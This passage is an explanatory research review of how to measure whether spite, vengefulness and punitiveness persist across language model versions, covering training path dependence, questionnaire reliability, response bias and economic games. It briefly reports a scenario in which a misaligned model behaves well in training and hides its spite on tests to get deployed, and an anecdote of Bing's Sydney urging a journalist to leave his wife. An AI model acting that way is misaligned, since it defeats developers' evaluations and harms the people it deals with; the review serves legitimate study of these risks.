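# Measuring whether spite, retaliation and punitiveness persist across versions of a language model

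## Which dispositions are being tracked, and why does it matter whether they persist?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build chatbots and automated agents on these models and regularly replace them with new versions. Each version has dispositions such as politeness, meaning stable tendencies to behave in a particular way across many situations, including ones that its training never covered. Some researchers worry about spite, vengefulness and a readiness to punish harshly, because an AI system with real power and one of these dispositions could turn a dispute into a catastrophe. They want to know whether a disposition that appears in one version will persist in the next.

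### Spite and its neighbors

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organization that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. CLR's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), by Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, defines spite as a preference for frustrating what others want. A spiteful agent wants this for its own sake, though perhaps only under some conditions. Vengefulness is spite toward those the agent believes have wronged it. Spite can also target a particular group, or anyone at all.

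Retaliation means harming someone, or ceasing to cooperate with them, in response to what they did. Punitiveness is a tendency to impose or recommend disproportionately large punishments for wrongdoers. Both terms leave the motive open, whereas deterrence means punishing, or threatening to punish, in order to prevent future harm.

Suppose Ana lends tools to her neighbor Ben, who breaks her drill and refuses to pay for it. Ana stops lending him anything. That is retaliation, whatever her reason. If she hopes Ben will take more care with the next drill, she is practicing deterrence, and she will lose interest when he sells his house. If she blocks the driveway that day so that his movers cannot park, when this can only make Ben miserable, she is vengeful. If she does the same to a newcomer who has never borrowed anything, she is spiteful in the general sense. If she chairs the street's tool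 library and proposes a lifetime ban for every late return, she is punitive, possibly without wishing anybody ill.

Ana's refusal to lend Ben a ladder looks the same whether she means to teach him or to hurt him. Only a change in circumstances, such as Ben moving away, can reveal her motive, and game experiments on language models rely on such changes. The distinction matters in practice because an agent that never responds to cheating encourages more of it, so most people want AI systems to be capable of some deterrence.

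Tracking these dispositions doesn't require a claim about what a model feels. In *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024), a later CLR document, Mia Taylor gives a behavioral criterion for preferences. A system prefers a consequence if it chooses actions that it believes will make that consequence more likely, across a wide range of contexts, including ones outside its training.

In humans, a motive can persist even where it no longer serves its purpose. Vengefulness probably evolved partly because it deters others, yet people in economic games take revenge even when they know they will never meet the other player again, according to a 2019 review of the psychology of revenge quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk. People setting a punishment also attend more to whether it matches the offense than to whether it will prevent another. *What is malevolence?* explains that spitefulness and vengefulness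 belong to a family of "dark traits", including sadism and psychopathy, most of which correlate positively with each other in people. Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up these traits together, but that is a guess until someone measures it.

### How developers make a model, and what a successor inherits

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing. The resulting model has no default personality. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* compares it to a supercharged autocomplete that learns to mimic the author of whatever text it is given. For example, it would continue a sermon in the voice of a preacher and a feud in the voice of one of the parties.

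Developers next fine-tune the model on examples of the behavior they want, typically conversations in which a helpful assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks and receives rewards, some based on human ratings and others on automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. Training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. Developers intend some of these stages specifically to shape the values the system will act on (Brown and Young, 2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*).

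In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) say that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later stages of training elicit and refine one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, nearly every model can simulate vindictive characters, since human writing is full of them, and versions differ in how much of that vindictiveness ends up in the Assistant.

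What training changes is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A model version is one particular set of trained weights. It may be a checkpoint, which is a copy that developers save partway through training, or a release, which is a version they offer to users under a name. The names say little about ancestry. A successor may share any of the following with its predecessor:

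- **Weights.** The developer takes the old model and trains it further, so whatever the old weights encoded is still there at the start.
- **Data.** The developer trains a new model from scratch on much of the same text and many of the same examples.
- **Training recipe.** The stages, rewards and instructions to human raters stay the same while the data changes.
- **Only the developer.** The new model has a new design, new data and new methods, and what remains is the company's view of how its models should behave.

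Training data can connect models in unplanned ways. In 2023 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, urged him to leave his wife. According to a comment posted on Understanding AI, Roose has since written that other AI assistants often treated him badly because he had criticized Sydney. Their hostility probably came from public accounts of the quarrel in their training text. This is only an anecdote, and a model could pick up hostility to Roose from such text without being vengeful in general. Still, it shows that hostility toward a person can pass between models that share no weights.

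### Why CLR thinks spite is worth singling out

Spite makes destructive conflict more attractive to the spiteful party. Suppose a war would destroy 10 units of resources for each of two AI systems, and one of them counts every unit its rival loses as half a unit gained. That system values its net loss at 10 − 5 = 5 units, so it will accept a risk of war that a system indifferent to its rival's losses would refuse. Winning also becomes more valuable, because the loser ends up with less. A spiteful system might also create suffering simply because it values doing so.

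The CLR post gives four ways in which training could produce such a preference. Spite can work as a commitment device, because opponents give in more easily if they believe an agent will bear heavy losses to hurt them, so the agent scores well. It can be a direct proxy for reward, because if developers keep the agent with the highest score, lowering every other agent's score is as good as raising its own. A model can also imitate spite from human demonstrators who retaliate when they gain nothing from it. Spite can also arise by accident, when a tendency that was harmless in training extends to new situations in a harmful form.

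Agents that play a repeated game may accidentally settle on a "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other side defects once and then punishing forever. If every agent adopts this policy, none defects, so none is punished. The harshness never lowers the agents' reward in training, so training never removes it. A test that observed only ordinary play would also miss it.

Many dangerous tendencies could arise in similar ways. CLR concentrates on preferences because they are likely to be "stickier" than other parts of an agent's policy, since agents generally work to preserve them. An agent will drop a negotiating tactic when it finds a better one, but if it wants something, it has a reason to keep wanting it. This stickiness is part of the argument for early work.

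1. Spiteful AI systems are more likely to enter destructive conflicts or to cause suffering deliberately.
2. Once an advanced system has settled preferences, they tend to last.
3. Developers can predict and influence the cruder tendencies that form earlier in training, even if they cannot fully control the system's goals.
4. Those early tendencies predictably affect how spiteful the settled preferences will be.
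5. So early work on spite can reduce the danger for a long time afterward.

The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4, and CLR presents both as conditions that may fail. Step 2 explains only why an agent capable enough to protect its own goals would keep its preferences over its own lifetime. It gives no reason to expect the same preferences in a successor that developers train from scratch, unless the old model helps train the new one. For ordinary releases, continuity has to come through shared weights, data or methods.

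### High and low path dependence

Whether early influence lasts depends on how much the order and details of training events shape the final model, a property researchers call path dependence. CLR's framework comes from Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which contrasts two simplified worlds.

If training is highly path dependent, similar training runs can produce very different models. In CLR's account of this case, a model first acquires a loose set of motivations that happen to earn reward, and at some point these combine into a more coherent goal. By then the model understands that scoring highly in training is the way to get deployed, so it scores highly whatever its goal is, and further training no longer corrects the goal. A motivation such as "harm agents who cross me" would therefore have to be removed before the coherent goal forms.

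When path dependence is low, similar training runs produce much the same model. The result depends only on the training objective and the kinds of solution that neural networks find easiest. Early nudges have no lasting effect, so a developer who wants less spite has to change the objective, for instance by no longer selecting agents for beating one another. Even that works only if the model adopts the new objective in a form that carries over to new situations as intended.

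Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of a language model that researchers had fine-tuned on identical data sometimes behaved quite differently on related tasks, and repeated reinforcement learning runs with the same setup can succeed or fail outright. But networks learning arithmetic can perform poorly for a long time and then learn the exact algorithm, apparently unaffected by the earlier poor performance. He leaned slightly toward low path dependence but allowed that there might be a continuum between the two.

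Dispositions can persist between versions whether path dependence is high or low, but for different reasons. If it is high, the best evidence about a model is an earlier checkpoint from the same training run, and a successor trained from scratch could turn out differently even with the same recipe. If it is low, a separate model trained with the same data and recipe is a good guide, but a measurement taken midway through training may mislead.

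Newer experiments suggest that the answer depends on what one measures. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that models of different designs and sizes go through the same phases in pretraining, starting with one in which their predictions come to track how common each word is. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), changing only the order of a small model's training text changed how long it spent in each phase, but not the phases themselves. These findings concern word prediction, however, and a model could go through the same phases and end up with any temperament.

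Goals look more dependent on history. Brown and Young trained 108 simple agents to find colored shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then had the agents choose between pairs of objects, many of which had never appeared in training. A single score per object predicted about 90% of the held-out preferences. Values from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second stage did not reward. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change what the agent ended up pursuing. This is close to what step 4 requires, although the networks were tiny and did not process language.

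The best evidence from language models is less encouraging for early intervention. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, copied a partly trained model with a billion weights and ended each copy's pretraining on different text, equal to about 1% of the text already used. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages and another on discussions of harmful requests and how to handle them. After identical fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. Both were then trained on the same pairs of better and worse answers, which cut the web copy's refusal rate by 32 percentage points and the other copy's by 24. So two versions can look alike on a test and still respond differently to further training.

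The order of the text also mattered. Later training removed 2.6 points of refusal on one set of harmful prompts when the safety material came last, and 12.7 points when the same material came first, followed by filtered web text. This is path dependence, but it favors late influence over early. The protection also shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when Lu and colleagues gave the same amount of text to a model that had already read about eighty times as much. These results concern refusal, and nobody knows whether spite would behave the same way.

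Reinforcement learning could go either way, and a small calculation shows why. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), the research group Geodesic considers a learner with several ways of doing a task. Let π₁ and π₂ be the current probabilities of two ways that earn the same reward r, and let r̄ be the learner's average reward. Training strengthens each way in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average, which gives

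d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(r − r̄).

As long as some other option does worse, r − r̄ is positive, so whichever way starts out more common becomes even more common. For example, suppose an AI negotiator can reach the same price either firmly or vindictively. If the reward depends only on the price, the style that was more common before reinforcement learning will tend to take over. If vindictiveness gets better prices, starting out mostly firm can delay it, but in this toy model enough training eventually produces it. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a different toy model, that sufficiently diverse reinforcement learning can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out rare.

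Geodesic offers its model as an aid to intuition and lists the persistence of traits in real language models as an experiment still to run. If Geodesic's model is roughly right, whether early dispositions last depends on the reward. A spiteful tendency should persist if the reward neither favors nor penalizes it, but its origins should matter little if the reward does either strongly.

### From measuring traits to explaining them

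CLR next proposed measurements. Taylor introduced the term "s-risk conducive properties" for features that would make a powerful AI system more likely to start or escalate a conflict leading to suffering on a vast scale (an "s-risk"). Some are capabilities or missing capabilities, such as the inability to find a compromise. Some are tendencies to make large threats, to escalate, or to punish excessively. Others are preferences, such as spite, vengefulness and an appetite for risk. Taylor proposed to define these properties precisely, build tests for them, and use the tests on current models to learn which features of training and prompting bring them out.

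Taylor described CLR as "fairly uncertain" whether such research would yield methods or insights that transfer to far more advanced systems. Researchers cannot stage a realistic conflict between two powerful AIs to see whether a test predicts how it unfolds. Instead, they can check whether a test predicts behavior across the contexts they can set up, whether different tests of the same trait agree, and whether results hold across models of different sizes. Taylor was more confident that the work would train people to do this kind of research than that it would produce tools for the systems CLR fears.

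The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since changed its emphasis, and its *Research* page now marks Taylor's agenda "Superseded". In the successor document, *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026), Niels Warncke writes that CLR is still interested in measuring these properties but now concentrates on understanding and steering how they emerge. The new agenda also covers motives for creating suffering outside conflict, such as sadism. Its unit of study is the persona, a bundle of tendencies that go together. If training on one trait brings along others from the same bundle, a model could become spiteful without ever seeing an example of spite. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) were especially concerned with training in which a weak overseer misses cheating. By the middle of 2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026*, CLR had decided to narrow the work to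 malevolent personas.

Continuity remains just as important after this change of emphasis. An explanation of how spite arises in current models will help with future ones only if the same causes keep operating, and comparing versions is one of the few ways to find out.

CLR expects all of this to matter most if alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their operators intend, falls short. Taylor reasons that a fully aligned system whose operator disliked spite would be motivated to remove the trait itself, and an operator who liked spite would not adopt measures against it. That leaves systems that developers can influence, but not enough to align them fully. The 2023 post also considers a possible drawback, which is that rivals might offer worse deals to an AI they believed was less spiteful. The post describes this effect as small and spite reduction as moderately more likely to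 do good than harm, but it explicitly disclaims confidence that spite reduction could work in a misaligned system.

In CLR's high path dependence scenario, the dangerous system behaves well in training because good behavior gets it deployed. It would have the same reason to avoid showing spite on a test, which would make its spite hard to measure.

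## What would have to stay the same for a disposition to count as continuous?

Suppose a developer replaces a model that sometimes punishes partners who cheat it. Whether the tendency survives in the new version depends on what one takes "the tendency" to be. There are at least four candidates:

- **Average level.** How often the model does it overall, such as harming a partner in 20% of test cases.
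- **Ordering.** Where the model stands relative to other models on the same test.
- **Conditional policy.** What the model does in response to what, such as harming partners who cheat and leaving the rest alone.
- **Internal cause.** Whatever in the weights produces the behavior, such as a learned rule about deterrence or a preference for seeing cheats lose.

Imagine a test with 200 trading tasks. The partner cheats in half of them and deals fairly in the other half, and afterwards the model may pay a small fee to cut the partner's earnings. Models from two rival companies do this in 10% and 30% of all tasks. Here are an old version and two possible successors:

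| | After cheating | After fair dealing | Average | Place among the three companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40% | 0% | 20% | Second |
| Successor X | 20% | 20% | 20% | Second |
| Successor Y | 24% | 0% | 12% | Second |

The old version retaliates, while X harms everyone alike, which looks much more like general spite. The last two columns don't show this difference, and on their own they would suggest perfect continuity between the two. Y does less harm than the old version but still harms only cheats. A model's rank can also change when the model doesn't. If the harsher rival's next release dropped from 30% to 15%, the old version would become the harshest of the three.

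The table leaves out the internal cause. Perhaps the old version punished cheats because it had learned that a partner who loses money behaves better next time, whereas Y punishes them only to make them lose. As with Ana and Ben, the difference would show up only when the partner is about to leave. A cause can also persist when the score changes. Later training might add a strong reluctance to harm anyone, which usually overrides the original cause but fails to in some untested situation.

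Conditional policy comes closest to what "disposition" means, since a disposition is a tendency that holds across situations. The average level depends partly on which situations the testers chose. With 150 cheating tasks and 50 fair ones, the old version would average 30% and X still 20%, so they match in the table only because of the mix of tasks tested. The internal cause would be the best guide to behavior in new situations, but it is the hardest to observe.

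### What a test needs before its scores can be compared

A test is reliable if the same model gives the same result twice. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes three forms of reliability. Test-retest reliability means that repeating the identical test gives similar scores. Parallel-forms reliability means that scores stay similar when the questions are reworded. Internal consistency means that answers to different questions about the same trait agree.

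Language models can answer very consistently when a prompt is repeated exactly, but inconsistently when its wording changes slightly. If testers set a model to always choose its most probable next token, its answers hardly vary from run to run. Yet Lin describes an experiment in which relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences.

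Validity concerns what a score means, and here the practical question is whether the test predicts behavior elsewhere. Reliability limits validity because the observed correlation between a test and another behavior can be at most the square root of the test's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate with another behavior at no more than about 0.63, even if researchers measure that behavior perfectly. Established human questionnaires usually have reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90.

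A reliable test can still be invalid. Lin's example is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time.

Comparing two versions requires something more, measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. The usual way to express it is to write the answer to a question as

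x = τ + λθ + ε,

where θ is the disposition, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it, τ is a constant that the disposition doesn't affect, and ε is noise. Invariance in the strict sense means that τ, λ and the amount of noise are the same for both versions.

Suppose a model rates from 1 to 5 how far it agrees that a cheat deserves a fine, and its rating rises from 2 to 3 with the new release. Ignoring noise, suppose the old version had τ = 0, λ = 1 and θ = 2. The new version might have θ = 3, which is a real change. Or θ might still be 2 but τ might have risen to 1, because the model agrees more readily with everything. Or λ alone might have risen to 1.5, because the model's answers depend more strongly on the same attitude. The score is 3 in each case, so the score alone can't show whether the disposition changed.

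A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only that λ stays the same, which is enough for some purposes. If τ has changed between versions but is equal for questions about cheats and questions about honest partners, subtracting one answer from the other cancels it. Testers could then compare how strongly each version's answers depend on cheating, even though they couldn't compare the averages. This is another reason to measure conditional policy.

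*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, notes that some specialists in cross-cultural surveys consider the strict standard excessive, and that a well-known index of human values fails it across countries. It would be unreasonable to hold AI tests to a standard that respected human surveys don't meet. But relaxing it wouldn't help us tell which of the three explanations is right. This problem is worse between releases, because a successor is often more capable and more likely to recognize a test.

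### A questionnaire for spite

*The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* (Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues, 2014) describes a questionnaire for measuring spite. The researchers wrote 31 statements, asked 946 students and 297 other American adults to rate their agreement from 1 to 5, and kept the 17 that best separated more spiteful people from less spiteful ones. One statement is about accepting a punch so that a disliked person receives two. Others are about leaving a parking space slowly because another driver wants it, or turning up loud music after a neighbor complains, even at the risk of a fine.

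Each statement involves some disadvantage to the respondent, which is how Marcus and colleagues distinguish spite from ordinary aggression. Their definition is therefore narrower than the Center on Long-Term Risk's, which requires that the agent want harm to others for its own sake but not that the agent be disadvantaged by it. A couple of the statements concern people who deserve punishment, so the scale also measures some vengefulness.

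The questionnaire is good by the usual standards. Its internal consistency was 0.94 in both samples, and its statements worked similarly for students and other adults, men and women, and ethnic majority and minority respondents. Spitefulness correlated with a measure of callousness at 0.65 and 0.71 in the two samples, and with proneness to guilt at about −0.5. But all of these results are based on self-report. Marcus and colleagues didn't check whether high scorers act spitefully, and suggested using economic games to find out.

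One problem with giving the scale to a language model is that a model has no car, neighbors or final exams, so it is unclear what its agreement with an item refers to.

The less obvious one is response bias, a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the statement says. Questionnaires guard against this with reverse-scored statements, where agreement indicates less of the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, show how to separate the two. Let F be the average answer to ordinary statements, R the average answer to reversed ones, and m the midpoint of the scale. Then

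trait = m + (F − R)/2 and bias = (F + R)/2 − m.

A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" gets a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1.

Ten of the original 31 spitefulness statements were reverse-scored, but only two of those were among the 17 selected. Two reversed statements offset little of the bias that arises when a model agrees with statements regardless of their content. If a new version rated every statement one point higher, its average spitefulness score would rise by (15 − 2)/17, or about 0.76 points, which would look like a large increase in spite.

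### How much do a model's scores move?

Most questionnaire research on language models uses broader inventories, especially those measuring the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models with between 1 billion and 685 billion weights and collected over two million answers. The researchers used a Big Five questionnaire and one for the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They asked the questions in 250 orders and tried 100 paraphrases of each.

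Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations over 0.3 on a five-point scale. Letting models reason before answering usually made them less consistent, apparently because they produced different justifications on different runs, yet many became more confident in each individual answer. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the context made answers more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones, though four is a small sample. Rewriting the questions to suit an AI system didn't make answers more consistent.

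Tosato and colleagues' conclusion that current models may lack the foundations for genuine behavioral consistency seems too strong. A standard deviation of 0.3 would result if a model changed one answer in ten by a single point, and averaging over many questions would remove some of that variation.

The same study found that larger models scored as kinder and less psychopathic on self-report questionnaires, sometimes beyond the normal human range. A successor that differs only in size may therefore look less malevolent on a questionnaire, either because it is less malevolent or because it is better at giving the answers expected of an assistant.

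Changing the situation a model is told to imagine can move its scores further. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a 60-point Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent systems, which are programs that run a model through a series of steps. Under neutral conditions, five repeated trials gave nearly identical results. They then told each system to imagine one of 12 contexts, such as being in a bar or having just lost a job. Some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores rose by as much as 10 points.

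The agent systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, both ran on GPT-4o-mini. On its own, GPT-4o-mini typically scored about 2 points lower on conscientiousness when told that it was in a particular place. CAMEL scored 4 to 6 points lower, and AutoGen nearly 20 points lower in several places. The weights were the same, so the surrounding software must have caused the difference. A developer who tests the old version in one product and the new version in another could easily mistake a change in the software for a change in the model's disposition.

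The models may still have dispositions despite these shifts. A model told to imagine losing its job is partly following an instruction to play a role, and people's answers also depend on their circumstances. If two versions shifted in the same way in the same contexts, their conditional policies would match even though neither had a fixed score.

### Why Google's researchers turned to situations

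Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, started from standard questionnaires but doubted that a model's descriptions of itself would match its behavior. They therefore built situational judgment tests, which describe a realistic dilemma with two courses of action, one that expresses the trait being tested and one that goes against it.

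The team selected 155 questionnaire statements and turned each into a claim about the advice a model gives. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a claim about recommending this to people who are upset. A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, and the team kept the 2,262 that all three human reviewers approved. Ten other people chose the better action in each scenario. The 25 models were told to commit to one action and answered in their own words, and another model classified their answers.

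Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-ratings with the actions they recommended, using only scenarios on which people disagreed so that a model couldn't do well just by knowing the socially correct answer. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The self-ratings therefore understated how impulsive most models were, and they often failed to predict which models would be more impulsive than others.

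The four traits were empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, so the study doesn't measure spite. The closest scenario involves a colleague who is spreading damaging lies about the user in an office where people hate conflict. Eight in ten people recommended confronting the colleague immediately, while Gemini 3 Flash advised letting it go. Even a scenario about revenge would show only what the model advises, and a model that gives forgiving advice might act differently when somebody cheats the model itself.

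*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a similar gap with tasks in which models acted for themselves. The researchers first compared six models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The assistant versions described themselves more consistently, with about 40% less variability on the Big Five. The researchers then gave 12 assistant models tasks such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that human research predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

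The researchers also told models to adopt an agreeable character. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but they were no more likely to give in to a user's opinion. In the largest models, self-description and behavior were more often linked in the direction seen in people. For Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, this happened in 82% of cases. The gap may therefore shrink with scale, but for most of these models a steadier self-description was a poor guide to behavior.

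### Do models have traits at all?

Some researchers think that models have dispositions that good tests can measure. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) credits a model with a trait only if its answers pass all of a set of reliability and validity checks. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes this framework, which covers 18 models, as scientifically validated.

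In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. The questionnaires included measures of social dominance and sadistic impulse. Repeated runs of one model resembled each other far more than runs of different models did, so the researchers could identify a model from its answers. Nearly all the traits varied by model. Most models reported little sadism or desire for dominance, although Kimi-K2 stood out on dominance.

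Shao and colleagues call these response patterns, not human personalities. Two of their results show why comparing versions requires care. First, models in the same family can have different profiles. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same profile, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and its smaller "Lite" variant clearly differed. Second, the share of questions without a usable answer ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If a new version declines different questions from its predecessor, the average can change even if both versions give the same answer to every question they both answer.

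The opposing view is that the scores mostly reflect how the test asks its questions. Lin compares repeated personality testing to "prompt archaeology", which digs up whatever associations the wording activates. The strongest quantitative evidence comes from Meyer and colleagues, who gave 56 models 29 measures of personality and attitudes to risk. People who agree with ordinary statements tend to disagree with reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 across the Big Five. In the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. That means response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models on these traits, against 9–16% between people. Five models gave every statement the same rating. Bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models but still above the human level.

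Both sets of findings can be true. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias is fairly stable, so a model could be easy to recognize from its answers because it reliably favors high numbers. Reproducible answers therefore don't prove that Shao and colleagues measured traits. But a bias toward high numbers can't easily explain why most of their models scored high on kindness and low on sadism, since it would tend to raise both scores. Models may share a real tendency to describe themselves as kind, and the differences between them may be mostly bias.

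This is a problem for measuring continuity with questionnaires, because comparing two versions means measuring exactly such differences. It isn't conclusive for spite, which Meyer and colleagues didn't test, and they warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. Better instruments may find them. Lin cites a test that infers a model's general positivity from its reactions to 5,000 neutral words. The test's scores correlated above 0.85 with the tone of the model's later writing. Taubenfeld and colleagues also found consistency. Even where people split evenly, a model's repeated answers to one scenario agreed over 91% of the time on average. In a blog post about the study, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) add that leading models often leaned in different directions on such questions.

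Observing choices doesn't remove response bias, however. Meyer and colleagues found that when choosing between gambles, some models prefer whichever option has a particular label or position. If a game always lists "reduce the other player's payoff" as option B, a new version that has merely come to favor B will look more spiteful than its predecessor. Testers need to put the harmful choice under each label equally often.

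## How can games tell spite from retaliation, deterrence and self-interest?

An economic game gives each player a few options and specifies how many points each player gets for every combination of choices. Testers can therefore measure how much a player gives up to harm another. If a model gives up points to make another player worse off and has nothing to gain by it, ordinary self-interest can't explain the choice. Testers can then rule out retaliation by changing what the other player did, and deterrence by changing whether the game continues. In 2023 the Center on Long-Term Risk listed good tests for spite among the problems still to be solved.

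A model can't spend the points it earns, so a game shows only how it acts when a prompt says that a choice will lose it points. Despite this limitation, a game requires the model to choose an action rather than just describe itself.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
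|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, they get 3 | You get 0, they get 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, they get 0 | You get 1, they get 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, you earn more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But you each get only 1 point if you both defect, compared with 3 if you both cooperate. In the repeated version, the players remember earlier rounds, so if you defect now you can lose the other player's cooperation later. One well-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The grim trigger is harsher, because after the other player defects once, it defects in every later round.

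An obvious measure of retaliation is how often a player defects immediately after the other player has defected. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, define it this way for a tournament between language models and 240 classical strategies. The trouble is that a player who always defects gets a perfect score. Figures from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, show how misleading this can be:

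| | Defects after a defection | Defects after cooperation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5% | 7.2% | 88.3 points |

GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of what the other player does, while Claude Opus 4.6 plays something close to tit-for-tat. Judged by the raw rate alone, however, GPT-5 Nano looks slightly more retaliatory. Subtracting the second column from the first shows how much the other player's move matters. If these were two versions of one model, a developer who looked only at the raw rate would see a change of 3.5 points and conclude that little had happened.

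The corrected measure can still go wrong if the opponent reacts to the model's moves. Suppose a model defects without provocation against tit-for-tat. Its opponent defects in the next round, and if the model then defects again, the measure counts this as retaliation, even though the model defected first. Using opponents whose moves are fixed in advance avoids the problem.

The measure also doesn't show why a player defects. Defecting against a likely defector earns the player 1 point instead of 0, may discourage the other player from defecting again, and cuts the other player's payoff from 5 to 1. The motive could therefore be self-interest, deterrence or revenge.

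### Putting a price on spite

The simplest model of spite says that a player tries to maximize

utility = own payoff − s × other player's payoff,

where s measures how spiteful the player is. A player with s = 0 cares only about their own payoff, and a negative s means that they want the other player to do well. The AI system in the earlier war example, which counted each unit its rival lost as half a unit gained, had s = 0.5.

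Now let the player pay a cost c to destroy k points of the other player's payoff. This changes their utility by −c + sk, so they will do it only if

s > c/k.

Many punishment experiments let a player spend 1 point to remove 3 from another player. With c = 1 and k = 3, the player spends the point if s is greater than 1/3. At s = 0.5, spending it changes their utility by −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so they spend it. At s = 0.2, the change is −1 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, so they keep it.

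Varying k gives an estimate of s. If a model refuses to spend 1 point to destroy 2 but agrees when it would destroy 3, its s is between 1/3 and 1/2. Testers could give two versions of a model the same values of k and check whether both switch from refusing to agreeing at the same value. They should include some trials with k = 0, where spending a point harms nobody. Spite gives no reason to spend then, so a model that still does has probably misunderstood the game.

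The formula also shows why a single round of the prisoner's dilemma can't detect spite. Defecting raises a player's own payoff as well as lowering the other player's, so a player with s = 0 and a player with s = 5 would both defect every time. The game can detect the opposite of spite, because to cooperate with a cooperator in a single round, a player must value the other's points more than two-thirds as much as their own.

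A money-burning game is a much better test, because a player pays to destroy another player's money and earns nothing from it. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), human players each had 40 tokens and could spend them to destroy another person's 100-token bonus. Each token spent destroyed 5, so the threshold is s = 0.2. But the targets had used a language model to look up an answer, and the study tested whether people would punish such undeserved earnings. A test of general spite would need targets who had done nothing to annoy anyone.

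Even then, some people burn money because they dislike inequality. In their review of research on how people value each other's payoffs, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) treat envy, aversion to inequality and spitefulness as separate theories. Giving both players the same number of points at the start helps to distinguish these motives. If both have 20 points and one spends 1 to remove 3 from the other, they end up with 19 and 17. A player who dislikes inequality would find this worse than the equal start, but a sufficiently spiteful player would prefer it.

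A choice that looks spiteful may also be a mistake, and for language models this is probably the most common explanation. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) classifies a broken promise as sabotage when it lowers both the model's own payoff and the group's. In five-player games, average sabotage rates ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 14% for DeepSeek-v3.2. No model did this in the public goods game, where the selfish choice is easy to find. Most cases came from games about overfishing and crowded bars, where the best choice depends on guessing what everyone else will do. The models seem more likely to have guessed badly than to have wanted to hurt anyone.

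### Taking away the future

Punishment can deter a player only if there are later rounds. Suppose a model spends 3 points to remove 9 from a player who cheated it, and the cheater then behaves better, which earns the model 2 points in every later round. With two rounds left, the model earns back 4 points, for a net gain of 1, but in the final round it just loses the 3 points. A model that punishes only to improve future behavior should therefore not punish in the final round or in a one-shot game.

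Changing the victim separates vengefulness from general spite. Assuming that harm is cheap enough to be worth it, the three motives predict the following:

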